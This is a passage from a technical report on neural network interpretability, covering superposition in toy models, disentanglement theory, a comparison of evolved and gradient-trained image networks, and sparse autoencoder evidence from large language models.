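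| Solution | W | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first feature, drop the second | (1, 0) | Ip/3 |
| Keep the second feature, drop the first | (0, 1) | p/3 |
| Store both in opposite directions | (1, −1) | (1 + I)p²/6 |

Sharing works better than dropping the second feature when p is below 2I/(1 + I). If the second feature is one tenth as important as the first (I = 0.1), this threshold is about 0.18. The best of these solutions changes abruptly from one to the other at the threshold. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each combination of importance and sparsity and found similarly sudden changes, which they compare to phase changes in physics.

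Shi and colleagues point to another solution for the version without b, a "confused feature" solution that Tom McGrath describes in a comment published with the original work. Both features point the same way, with W near (0.71, 0.71), and the network outputs their average for each. If the features are equally important, the loss is p/3 − p²/4. This is lower than the loss of the opposite pair once p exceeds 4/7, so at high densities the network does best by averaging the two features.

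### Fractions of a dimension

To describe how much room a feature gets, Elhage and colleagues define its fractional dimension as

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)².

Here ‖wᵢ‖ is the length of the feature's direction, ŵᵢ is the same direction rescaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. If all the directions have length 1, the expression equals 1 divided by the sum of 1 and the squared overlaps with the other features.

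| Arrangement | Squared overlaps with the others | D |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair in one dimension | 1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle in two dimensions | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 | 1/1.5 = 2/3 |
| Pentagon in two dimensions | 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655 = 1.5 | 1/2.5 = 2/5 |
| Tetrahedron in three dimensions | 3 × 1/9 = 1/3 | 1/(4/3) = 3/4 |

A feature at right angles to all the others has D = 1, and a dropped feature has D = 0. In each row, the fractions of all the features add up to the number of dimensions.

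In a larger experiment with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the fractions clustered at the values in the table and at 3/8 (eight features in three dimensions) instead of varying smoothly with sparsity. The 30-dimensional space had split into small subspaces at right angles to one another, each containing one of these shapes, so features interfered only with others in the same subspace.

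Elhage and colleagues thought the shapes seemed "too elegant to be true" and were probably partly specific to their model. But part of the pattern follows from geometry. Ivanov and colleagues prove that when the fractions add up to the number of available dimensions, the features must fall into separate blocks and spread evenly over the dimensions of each block.

The fractional dimension doesn't measure whether a decoder can recover a feature. It squares the overlaps, so two features that point the same way also get 1/2 each, as in McGrath's solution, even though no decoder could tell them apart.

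### Sharing that helps and sharing by accident

Sparsity encourages sharing in this model, but a more exact condition is available for a network that researchers can solve on paper. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, studied a network that has to output a weighted sum of the squares of its input features, using fewer squaring neurons than there are features. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss is

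(κ − 1) Σᵢ (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)², with the second sum over all pairs i ≠ j.

Here vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The kurtosis κ is the average fourth power of a feature's value, and it is high when rare, large values account for most of the variance. The first term penalises errors in a feature's own contribution, and the second penalises interference.

The two terms carry equal weight at κ = 3, the kurtosis of a bell curve. At or below this value, sharing dimensions never helps, so the m most important features get a dimension each and the network drops the rest. Above it, features of intermediate importance share dimensions. A feature that is active with probability p, and equally likely to be +a or −a when active, has a kurtosis of 1/p, which is above 3 when the feature is active on fewer than a third of inputs. At p = 0.05 the kurtosis is 20, and features share dimensions if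 their importance is between about 10% and 100% of the level at which a feature gets a whole dimension.

In this model, sparsity matters because it raises the kurtosis. A feature that is never exactly zero could also cross the threshold if it occasionally takes extreme values. The shared features form one large, less orderly block, whereas in the ReLU network they formed small polygons, so the shapes depend on the design of the network.

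Training can also mix features when there is no shortage of neurons. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, trace this to chance and call it incidental polysemanticity. Random initial weights sometimes tie two features most strongly to the same neuron, and training then strengthens the overlap. For example, if 100 features each start out strongest on a random one of 1,000 neurons, about five pairs will share a neuron. Regularisation (an added penalty that keeps activations or weights small) and noise in the neurons can both preserve this overlap.

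### Features that occur together

Features in real text aren't independent. Elhage and colleagues had already tested artificial features that switch on together. Training put these features at right angles when there was room. With less room it put them side by side, and with even less it merged them into one direction.

Prieto and colleagues took the correlations between features from Wikipedia. Their features are 10,000 common words, each with the value 1 if the word occurs in a passage and 0 if it doesn't. They trained the same kind of ReLU network on about 1.6 million passages. With 200 dimensions, related words such as sports terms formed clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. To filter out interference with a ReLU, a network needs a direction of length about 1 for every feature, so the squared weights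 add up to about d, the number of features. A layer that uses the correlations can have a total of only about m, the number of dimensions, so weight decay favours it.

The twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, because neighbouring months tend to appear in the same passages. A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, even though none of their directions were at right angles. For rarer words, recovery depended heavily on context. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members had an R² above 0.5 on real passages, but close to zero when the word was the only one active. The other words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81 per cent of the passages containing it. The ReLU and a negative constant suppressed most false alarms in similar passages without the word. These results make it harder to describe the layer as a store of separate items, since much of the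 reading for "Beatles" comes from words that usually appear with it.

A circle or a map can also appear without any correlation between features. In another experiment, Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the compass direction from one American city to another, and used each pair of cities only once. The learned vectors still contained a map of the country, because coordinates are useful for the task. The network's accuracy was 98 per cent originally, 93 per cent when only the coordinate directions were kept, and 22 per cent when they were removed. So we can't tell from the shape alone whether it comes from which words occur together, as the circle of months does, or from the network computing with coordinates, as the map does.

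### Superposition and scaling laws

A language model's loss falls roughly as a power of its size. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argue in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that superposition is an important part of the reason. They trained a version of the toy model in which some features are more frequent than others. They controlled the amount of superposition with an extra training term that either shrank the feature directions or pushed their lengths towards 1.

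When superposition is weak, the layer keeps only the most frequent features, and the loss depends on the total frequency of those it drops. If the i-th most frequent feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss of a layer with m dimensions falls as 1/m^(α − 1), so how fast it falls with m depends on the data.

When superposition is strong, every feature has a direction and the loss comes from the overlaps between directions. A squared-error loss depends on the squared overlaps, which average about 1/m for width m, so doubling the width halves the loss almost regardless of how frequent the features are. If feature frequency falls very steeply, with α above about 1.5, the loss falls faster, as 1/m^(2(α − 1)).

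To test the 1/m prediction, Liu and colleagues examined four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and used the rows of the final weight table, which converts activation vectors into scores for the next token, as the feature directions. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m. They found that the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/m^α, with α = 0.91 ± 0.04. They inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 for the Chinchilla models, which come from an earlier study of scaling.

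These exponents are close to the predicted value of 1, but they don't establish the cause. The overlaps are weak evidence because randomly chosen directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m. The losses are hard to interpret because the wider models in these families are also deeper. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that processing in the transformer's layers also contributes to the loss. They expect this contribution to shrink at a similar rate, but they have no formula for it. Other theories also predict 1/m scaling, including one in which many parameters do the same job with independent noise and averaging reduces the error. The rows of the final table are directions for tokens, which may not resemble the features in the middle of the network. Shi and colleagues suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when width or feature statistics change. A successful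 prediction would be much stronger evidence than a matching exponent.

### A dispute about computation

A network that computes in superposition evaluates more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. Elhage and colleagues trained an early example that outputs the absolute value of each feature. Since |f| = ReLU(f) + ReLU(−f), separate circuits would need two neurons per feature. With sparse inputs, the trained network used fewer by sharing neurons between features. When a feature wrongly excited another feature's output, another neuron could inhibit that output, and a final ReLU set any negative result to zero.

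In 2025 Dan Braun and colleagues introduced a larger example called compressed computation. A network with 50 ReLU neurons had to output the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features. If each neuron handled only one feature, the network could compute 50 of them exactly and drop the rest. A feature spread evenly between −1 and 1 has an average squared ReLU of 1/6, so dropping half the features gives a mean squared error of 1/12, or about 0.083, per active feature. The trained network had a lower error, apparently because it was computing in superposition.

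Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) found another explanation in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*. The original network stored its inputs along random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space, and a residual connection carried them straight to the output. Random directions overlap slightly, so a little of each feature leaked into the outputs for the others. Bhagat and colleagues showed that training this network is equivalent to training a plain one on the target ReLU(f) + Mf, where the matrix M comes from the overlaps, so the network was also learning to correct a linear leak.

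When Shi and colleagues removed the leak by setting M to zero, the advantage disappeared. A network trained with the leak returned to the 0.083 level as soon as they trained it further without one. Random tables also produced the advantage, which grew with the size of their entries up to a point. Shi and colleagues note that these are single runs without error bars, and a solution that Bhagat and colleagues built by hand from M didn't reach the trained network's loss. Still, removing the leak tests the original interpretation directly, and the result is hard to reconcile with it.

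Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) revived the idea in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* by training on the fourth power of the error instead of its square, with the leak removed. To see why the power matters, suppose a network can either get 50 outputs exactly right and the other 50 wrong by 1, or get all 100 wrong by 0.75. The squared errors add up to 50 in the first case and about 56 in the second, so a squared loss favours dropping half the features. The fourth powers add up to 50 and about 32, which favours spreading the error.

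As expected, the networks trained under squared error computed half the features and dropped the rest. Under every higher power tried, from 2.5 to 8, they computed all 100 about equally well. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim worked out how the fourth-power network does this. Each feature activates its own combination of five to seven neurons. Each neuron belongs to the combinations of 10 to 12 features, so a feature can be identified from its combination but not from a single neuron.

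They confirmed this by moving the activation values produced by one feature onto the neurons of another. The second feature then had the largest output in every pair tested. They also rebuilt the network from its combinations and three numbers, which gave a loss 1.13 times the original. Computing half the features and dropping the rest gave a loss about 28 times the original.

This is good evidence that the network computes in superposition. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) accepts the conclusion without the "likely" in the title. The network's method resembles the random combinations of neurons in the construction by Hänni and colleagues, but training also finds other methods. On the related task of computing pairwise ANDs, the network in *Compressed Computation* (2025) learned a dense circuit that spread each computation as widely as possible. The fourth-power network's outputs are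 also systematically too small, with an average slope of about 0.81 instead of the target's 1. Stefan Heimersheim is an author of all three papers in the dispute, so researchers are largely correcting their own example.

### From small networks to large ones

A network may memorise its training examples instead of learning the features the experimenter built into the data. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the toy model of Elhage and colleagues on limited sets of examples, with 10,000 sparse features and two dimensions. With few examples, the network memorised them. Their activation vectors formed a regular polygon with one corner per example, while the feature directions formed a disordered scatter. With many examples, the directions of five features formed a pentagon, and the network largely ignored the other features. Two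 outside researchers reproduced the main pattern, though one found that the transitions occurred at different amounts of data.

Toy models show that ordinary training can produce superposition, both for storing features and, under some losses, for computing with them, but they can't show that superposition explains the polysemantic neurons or the loss of a given language model. The toy results depend on what the true features are, how often they occur together and how much each one matters, and nobody knows these things for the language model. The training objectives also differ. A toy model is trained directly to recover every feature that counts toward its loss, while a language model is trained to predict the next token, which may require only some of its features and only approximate values for those. Elhage and colleagues themselves considered it "very unclear what to generalize to real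 networks".

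## Comparisons of networks that give the same output

To judge whether a network outside these toy models has mixed its features, researchers need either a definition of mixing that doesn't require a known list of features or another network to compare it with. Researchers studying disentanglement have tried to develop such a definition. The comparison can be made using pairs of networks that produce the same output but differ internally.

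### Disentanglement defined by symmetry

Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, start from changes in the world. In their example, a single object on a grid can step left, right, up or down, and can change colour in steps around a circle of hues. An object that steps off one edge reappears at the opposite edge. These changes do not alter the object's identity, so they count as symmetries. Together they form a group, a set of changes that one can combine and undo. This group splits into three subgroups, one each for horizontal moves, vertical moves and colour changes.

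A representation is disentangled with respect to such a split if its space divides into independent subspaces and each subgroup changes only its own subspace. It is linearly disentangled if each change also acts on its subspace as a linear map. For a grid with n columns, a network could store column x as the point

(cos(360° × x/n), sin(360° × x/n)).

If an object's column is represented as a point on a circle, a step to the right rotates that point by 360/n degrees, where n is the number of columns. This holds even when the object wraps around the edge, and rotation is linear. Three such circles, for column, row and hue, give a linearly disentangled representation in six dimensions.

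The subspaces don't have to follow the neuron axes, so the rotated layer from the first section is disentangled by this definition. A layer that holds more features than dimensions can't be disentangled with respect to all of them, because each independent subspace needs at least one dimension.

No network can disentangle certain factors, such as rotations about different axes. Turning a book 90 degrees about one axis and then about another leaves it in a different orientation from doing the same turns in reverse order. Rotations about the three axes therefore affect one another, and a representation has to keep them in a single subspace.

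The definition also depends on the chosen split. Suppose the grid has as many hues as columns. Instead of storing "column" and "hue", a network could store "column minus hue" and "hue", counting around the circle. This code is disentangled with respect to a different split, in which one subgroup moves the object sideways and the other moves it sideways and changes its hue by the same number of steps. However, changing only the hue changes both stored values. Higgins and colleagues consider the split into position and colour natural, but leave the problem of finding natural splits to future work. They suggest an agent could discover them by acting on the world.

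*Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) takes up that suggestion, and *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (2020) works on measuring the linear version. Both still define disentanglement relative to a given split.

### Why data alone can't identify the factors

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no amount of data can reveal the natural split without further assumptions.

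The bell curve gives the simplest case. Suppose a program draws pictures that differ in brightness, z₁, and size, z₂. The two are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

(1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2),

which depends only on the distance from the origin and so looks the same from every angle. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

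Each new factor has a variance of (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so u₁ and u₂ also follow independent bell curves. A second program could start from u₁ and u₂, convert them back and draw the same pictures, each as often as the first program does. But changing u₁ alone changes both brightness and size. Someone who sees only the pictures can't tell which program made them, however many pictures they see.

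The theorem covers any two or more independent factors whose distribution has a density. If the factors don't follow bell curves, one can stretch each of them until it does, rotate them together, and undo the stretching. This gives infinitely many other sets of factors that mix every original factor but produce the same data.

The alternatives are usually nonlinear, so assuming linearity helps rule them out. Locatello and colleagues mention Comon's 1994 result that independent factors can be identified if they are not normally distributed and the data are a linear mixture of them. In interpretability, the linear representation hypothesis serves as the linearity assumption, usually together with an assumption of sparsity.

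Locatello and colleagues also tested existing methods by training more than 12,000 networks on seven sets of images. The six methods they used compress each image into ten numbers and encourage those numbers to vary independently. The random seed and the training settings affected disentanglement more than the choice of method did. They found no way to pick out the well-disentangled networks without labels for the true factors, and no clear evidence that disentanglement reduced the number of examples needed for later tasks. Their follow-up, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), repeats that the theorem doesn't make unsupervised disentanglement hopeless, since real data may have structure that a suitable method can exploit.

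### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar and colleagues compared two networks with nearly identical outputs. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents, and the site mutated and combined them to make the next 15. Visitors could publish an image for others to continue from, and nobody set a target.

Each image came from its own small network, which takes a pixel's horizontal and vertical position, its distance from the centre and a constant, and returns the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every pixel draws the picture. An algorithm called NEAT started with very small networks and altered their weights, occasionally adding neurons and connections. It also chose each neuron's activation function from a set that included sines and bell curves. A bell curve of the horizontal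 position has the same value at x and −x, so one such neuron can make everything built on it symmetrical. In the skull's ancestry, left–right symmetry appeared between steps 20 and 36, long before the image looked like a skull.

Kumar and colleagues trained the second network with gradient descent, the standard training method. All three attempts to train a network with the evolved network's irregular wiring failed, so they rewrote the evolved network as an ordinary layered one that performs the same computation, with extra neurons to carry values unchanged across layers. They then replaced all the weights with random ones and trained the network for 100,000 steps to give the right colour at every pixel of a 256 × 256 image. The resulting skull looks identical to the original. The layered design can hold the evolved solution, so gradient descent could in principle have found it.

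These networks are unusually easy to inspect, because colouring each pixel by a hidden neuron's activation there gives a picture of everything the neuron does. In the evolved network, these pictures become symmetrical in early layers and stay symmetrical. Only 24 of them are distinct, and different neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the pictures are irregular patchworks with a lot of fine detail that looks nothing like a skull, and only the final output is symmetrical.

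Kumar and colleagues then varied single weights. In the evolved network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink, and the image still looked like a skull. In the trained network, similar changes distorted the image and usually broke its symmetry. They found the same contrast with a butterfly and an apple. In the evolved apple network, one weight swung the stem from side to side, while in the trained one, weights that changed the apple's size also changed its stem. The published examples are the best from both kinds of network, but the researchers also released every weight sweep.

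They call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is *fractured* because information about a single concept is split into disconnected pieces. For example, the network computes the two halves of the skull separately when one shared computation would do. It is *entangled* because things that should be independent affect one another, as in the mixing of mechanisms described in the first section. The ideal opposite is a unified factored representation, where each regularity appears once and independent things stay separate. They hypothesise that networks trained in the usual way towards a fixed goal tend to become fractured and entangled.

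Kumar and colleagues therefore write that the evolved network "does know" that the skull is symmetrical, but that the trained one doesn't. They mean that the evolved network's weights encode the pattern once and use it for both sides. Since the trained network's output is just as symmetrical, this use of "knows" adds a requirement about organisation to the three readings in the first section.

Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network was as orderly as the evolved one along directions other than its neurons. When they redrew each layer along its principal components, the directions in which its activations vary most, the pictures became slightly more regular. They also changed whole groups of weights along random directions, a test that doesn't favour the neuron axes, and the trained network's skull still lost its shape while the evolved network's stayed coherent. Networks with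 only ReLU neurons were disorderly too, so the unusual activation functions weren't responsible.

### Wiring or search history

Kumar and colleagues suspect that the evolved networks are orderly because of how they developed. Picbreeder's visitors found symmetry first and built on it, whereas gradient descent optimized directly for the finished image. They cite a 2011 experiment by Woolley and Stanley in which NEAT, the evolutionary algorithm Picbreeder uses, had to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets. The resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals, so the evolutionary algorithm alone can't explain the order.

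But the two skull networks also differed in their wiring. The evolved network uses only a few of the connections that the layered design allows, while the trained one was free to use them all. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the evolved network's sparse wiring, randomised its weights and trained it by gradient descent. With suitable settings, many of the neuron pictures were symmetrical, though the newly trained network was less orderly than the evolved one.

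Do and colleagues trained dense networks and repeatedly removed neurons whose pictures nearly duplicated another neuron's, retraining after each round. One network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343 and became visibly more regular. Three standard pruning methods did not produce this improvement when they cut the network to the same number of weights. To avoid judging by eye, they changed each weight in turn and had a vision-language model decide whether the image still showed a skull. All three standard methods scored zero, while their own method scored above zero on every image. The score also depended on depth, and the best depth differed between images.

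The score measures how well the image survives changes to the weights, which is only part of what Kumar and colleagues mean by good organisation. Still, these results make it hard to attribute the contrast to search history alone.

### Training for regularity

If gradient descent can find orderly networks, it may help to reward them directly. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, who include two authors of the original comparison, do this with a "unified factored organizer". This is an autoencoder, a second network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer and tries to reconstruct it. Its input is the main network's activations, and its reconstruction error becomes an extra loss:

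total loss = task loss + λ × reconstruction error,

where λ starts at zero and rises to a fixed value. The main network thus has to do its task with activations that a small autoencoder can compress. It can't cheat by shrinking them, because the method first rescales them to a fixed variance. The autoencoder itself trains only on the activations it already reconstructs best. Otherwise it would learn to accommodate the irregular ones, and the pressure on the main network would fade.

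One version compresses each neuron's activations across all inputs, which for an image network means compressing the picture those activations form. The other compresses a whole layer's activations for one input at a time.

In successful runs on the butterfly, both versions produced more symmetrical neuron pictures than ordinary training. The results varied with the random seed, and both networks drew the butterfly's body slightly less accurately. The first version also produced many redundant neurons, which Kumar and colleagues count as part of fracture. These networks therefore look more regular, but it isn't clear that they are more unified.

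In the second experiment, Sheppard and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96. For example, 5/2 = 51, because 2 × 51 = 102, which is 5 more than 97. There are 97 × 96 = 9,312 such problems, and the transformer trained on half of them. Networks typically memorise the training half quickly and solve the other half only much later, a delay known as grokking. The table gives the median number of steps until accuracy on the unseen half reached 99 per cent. Every run used weight decay, and each row covers eight seeds.

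| What the autoencoder compressed | Median steps | Speed-up | Seeds that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (weight decay alone) | 98,000 | 1 | 8 |
| Each attention weight, across inputs | 8,000 | 12.25 | 8 |
| A layer's attention weights, one input at a time | 13,000 | 7.54 | 8 |
| A layer's neurons, one input at a time | 31,000 | 3.16 | 8 |
| Each neuron, across inputs | 48,000 | 2.04 | 7 |
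| A layer's neurons, one input at a time, with an untrained autoencoder | 41,000 | 2.39 | 8 |

Without weight decay, the fastest version took 11,000 steps and ordinary training took 1.255 million, about 114 times as many, though two of the eight seeds failed.

The twelvefold figure comes from regularising attention, which the butterfly network doesn't have. The version that compresses each neuron's activations across inputs, as in one of the butterfly experiments, only doubled the speed. An untrained autoencoder also more than doubled it when applied to a layer's neurons, so some of the benefit probably comes from forcing activations into fewer dimensions. The step counts leave out the computation used to train the autoencoder, and the researchers tuned its settings by trial and error. The experiment is good evidence that pressure towards compressible activations can speed up generalisation.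 It doesn't measure fracture or entanglement, so it supports the link between them and poor generalisation only indirectly.

### From a skull to a language model

Kumar and colleagues present the skull network as a small version of a large model, where the whole image stands for everything the large model can do. The comparison is weak because each network learned a single image and was trained on every pixel, so nothing required it to apply a regularity to new cases. A language model, by contrast, is trained on a huge number of different texts that share the same regularity. Kumar and colleagues ask whether training on many skulls would produce a network that represents symmetry once, but they leave the experiment to others.

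The choice of images also favours the evolved networks. People bred these pictures, and people tend to like regularity. Each target also has a compact, orderly solution because an evolved network produced it. Nobody knows whether such a solution exists for predicting text. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) rebuilds Picbreeder with AI models in place of the human visitors, which could supply many more evolved networks for comparison.

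For large models, Kumar and colleagues rely mostly on evidence of inconsistent behaviour. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong each time with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. GPT-4o could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's. Kumar and colleagues take such cases as signs that a model uses separate mechanisms for what should be one skill. That doesn't follow, because a single adding mechanism would also fail if an earlier step extracted the numbers less reliably from one of the sentences. Identical outputs can also come from very different mechanisms, as with the skulls, so we can't conclude from GPT-4's correct answers that its mechanism is unified either.

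Evidence from inside large models is more relevant but mixed. Kumar and colleagues cite studies in which language models did arithmetic using rules of thumb that each covered a limited range of numbers. Sheppard and colleagues cite several studies that found smooth, regular arrangements of activations for counting, colours and days of the week. They suggest, but haven't tested, that models may represent well-covered topics in a unified way and rare ones in fragments.

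### How much the output leaves open

The skull networks are one case. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) prove how general the problem is for networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear function. Such a network turns an input x into a hidden vector h = W₁x, then into an output W₂h. If W₁ is replaced with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is any invertible matrix, the hidden vector becomes Qh. The output stays the same because Q⁻¹ undoes Q, as with the rotated residual stream in the first section. With enough hidden neurons, the hidden vectors can have almost any arrangement. Braun and colleagues took a network that places items in a hierarchy and chose weights that arranged the items' hidden vectors in the shape of an elephant while keeping the outputs correct.

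Requiring robustness to noise in the weights narrows the choice among networks that give the same output, while requiring low error on new inputs or robustness to noise in the inputs does not. Consider a network with one hidden neuron that has to copy its input, so its two weights must multiply to 1. Both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) work. If each weight has a small random error with variance σ², an input of 1 produces an output error with a variance of about (w₁² + w₂²)σ². This is 2σ² for the first pair and about 100σ² for the second. In larger linear networks, requiring robustness to weight noise makes the similarities between hidden vectors reflect the task, and simulations with nonlinear networks showed a similar effect.

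Tolerance to mutation may help to explain the structure of Picbreeder's networks. Mutation altered the weights in every generation, and a line of images continued only if people still liked the altered versions, which favours networks that tolerate such changes. But the networks that Woolley and Stanley evolved towards fixed targets were also mutated and still became bloated, so tolerance to mutation is at best part of the explanation.

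Thomas (2025) argues in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* that two internal representations can agree on every observation and still respond differently to interventions. The two skull networks, for example, respond differently when a weight changes. Correct output therefore can't establish how a network is organised, although whether knowledge requires a particular organisation is a philosophical question.

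Examining a network's internals doesn't guarantee a single explanation of how it works either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) studied networks that compute simple logical functions and are small enough for researchers to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits, meaning subsets of a network's parts, reproduced the same behaviour, and several different algorithms matched the same network even under causal tests. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) raises the same concern about language models. One response is to accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour or lets people control it. On that view, two incompatible accounts of one network could both reach the highest level of the scale in the first section, and neither would be the only correct one.

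## Evidence from sparse autoencoders on trained models

If many descriptions fit the same network, researchers need a rule for choosing among them. The rule behind sparse autoencoders is to write each activation vector as a sum of as few directions as possible, all taken from one long list. Barez and colleagues trace the method to decades of earlier work on sparse coding.

### How the method works

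1. Researchers run a trained network on a large amount of text and record the activation vector h at one layer for each token.
2. An encoder turns each vector into a longer list of numbers, z = ReLU(Uh + b). The entries of z are called latents, and the ReLU keeps them from being negative. The researchers choose how many latents there are.
3. Each latent i has a direction Dᵢ. The autoencoder rebuilds the activation vector as ĥ = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … + c, where c is a constant vector.
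4. Training adjusts U, b, c and the directions to reduce ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ‖Dᵢ‖. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the size of the active latents.
5. A language model reads the texts that activate a latent most strongly and writes a label for it. Another model then uses the label to predict which new texts activate the latent, and its accuracy is the label's score.

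Most papers call step 3 the decoder. So far, though, this report has used "decoder" to mean whatever reads feature values from activations, which here is the encoder.

In the triangle of directions from the theory section, the vector (1, 0) equals both w₁ and 2w₁ + w₂ + w₃. Both sums reconstruct it perfectly, but the penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second, so training favours the first. Some designs replace the penalty with a fixed limit. TopK, for instance, keeps only the largest few latents and sets the others to zero.

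The sparse autoencoder method assumes something like superposition. If a layer held no more features than dimensions, older methods that return at most one direction per dimension could in principle list them all. Shi and colleagues add that the method assumes features are sparse, one-dimensional and present at a single layer. An autoencoder returns a reconstruction whether or not these assumptions hold, and researchers choose its number of latents, so a dictionary with a million entries doesn't show that the layer has a million features.

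### Claude 3 Sonnet

The main demonstration on a large model came from the AI company Anthropic in May 2024. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model Anthropic had released that March.

| Latents | Share inactive over 10 million tokens | Latents in use |
|---|---|---|
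| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations.

One latent in the largest dictionary responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all of its strongest activations occurred on references to the bridge, and some weaker ones occurred on references to other landmarks. It also responded to descriptions of the bridge in Japanese, Russian and Greek, and to pictures of it, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. When the researchers held the latent at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

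Another latent responded to errors in computer code. It was active on the misspelled variable name "rihgt" in three programming languages and on division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. Raising its activation made the model report an error in correct code, and lowering it made the model give the output that faulty code would have produced without the mistake.

For the latents tested, these interventions support causal use, level 5 on the scale in the first section. They provide less evidence about the rest of the dictionary. Shi and colleagues note that the examples were selected successes and that the researchers tuned the strength of each intervention by hand. In a random sample, latents were easier to interpret than neurons. But Templeton and colleagues mostly checked whether a latent's concept was present when the latent was active. They found it harder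 to measure whether the latent was active whenever the concept was present.

### Random directions and untrained networks

A dictionary's good score means little if one that has learned much less scores as well. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested whether autoencoders could recover known features from artificial activations. They built the activations from 3,200 features, each a direction in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally frequent, one design explained about 67 per cent of the variance but found only three of the 3,200. Another design, TopK, found 99.9 per cent of them, so the problem was solvable. With more realistic, unequal frequencies, TopK's share fell to 43 per cent and the other three designs found 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most frequent features.

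They then trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model. In one control, each latent's direction had to keep an overlap of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

| Test | Fully trained | Held near random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predictions from labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a named concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
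| Editing one attribute of a fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last test might try to make the model place Paris in Japan while still having Parisians speak French.

The constraint is fairly loose, because a direction with an overlap of 0.8 with its starting point can still have an overlap of about 0.6 with a direction worth learning. Two random directions in this model's residual stream typically overlap by only about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the explained variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. At one setting, however, the frozen directions matched the trained ones at detecting concepts from a single latent, with a score of 0.70. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

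Other tests do distinguish trained directions from random ones. Shi and colleagues describe work by Makelov and colleagues in which GPT-2 small had to identify who receives an object, and frozen random directions gave much less control over the model's answers than trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the usual tests, not a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

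A different control trains the autoencoder on an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of the Pythia language models with random numbers. In the larger models, labels for latents from the randomized network often scored about as well as labels for latents from the trained one. The scores fell to near chance only when each occurrence of a word received a new random vector at the input.

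An untrained network can produce these results because it still passes on which word it received. If the input is a sparse sum of directions, multiplying it by any weight matrix gives another sparse sum with the same feature values. The label scores did not reflect a difference between the latents, which became less tied to single words in later layers of the trained models but stayed close to single words in the randomised ones.

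Training makes a large difference in cases where researchers know what a network should represent. In a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues report, researchers could rebuild the board from a chess-playing transformer's latents with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.01 for an untrained copy. This is good evidence at level 2, that a stated decoder can read the values, though ordinary linear probes scored higher, at 0.98.

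### Different seeds, different latents

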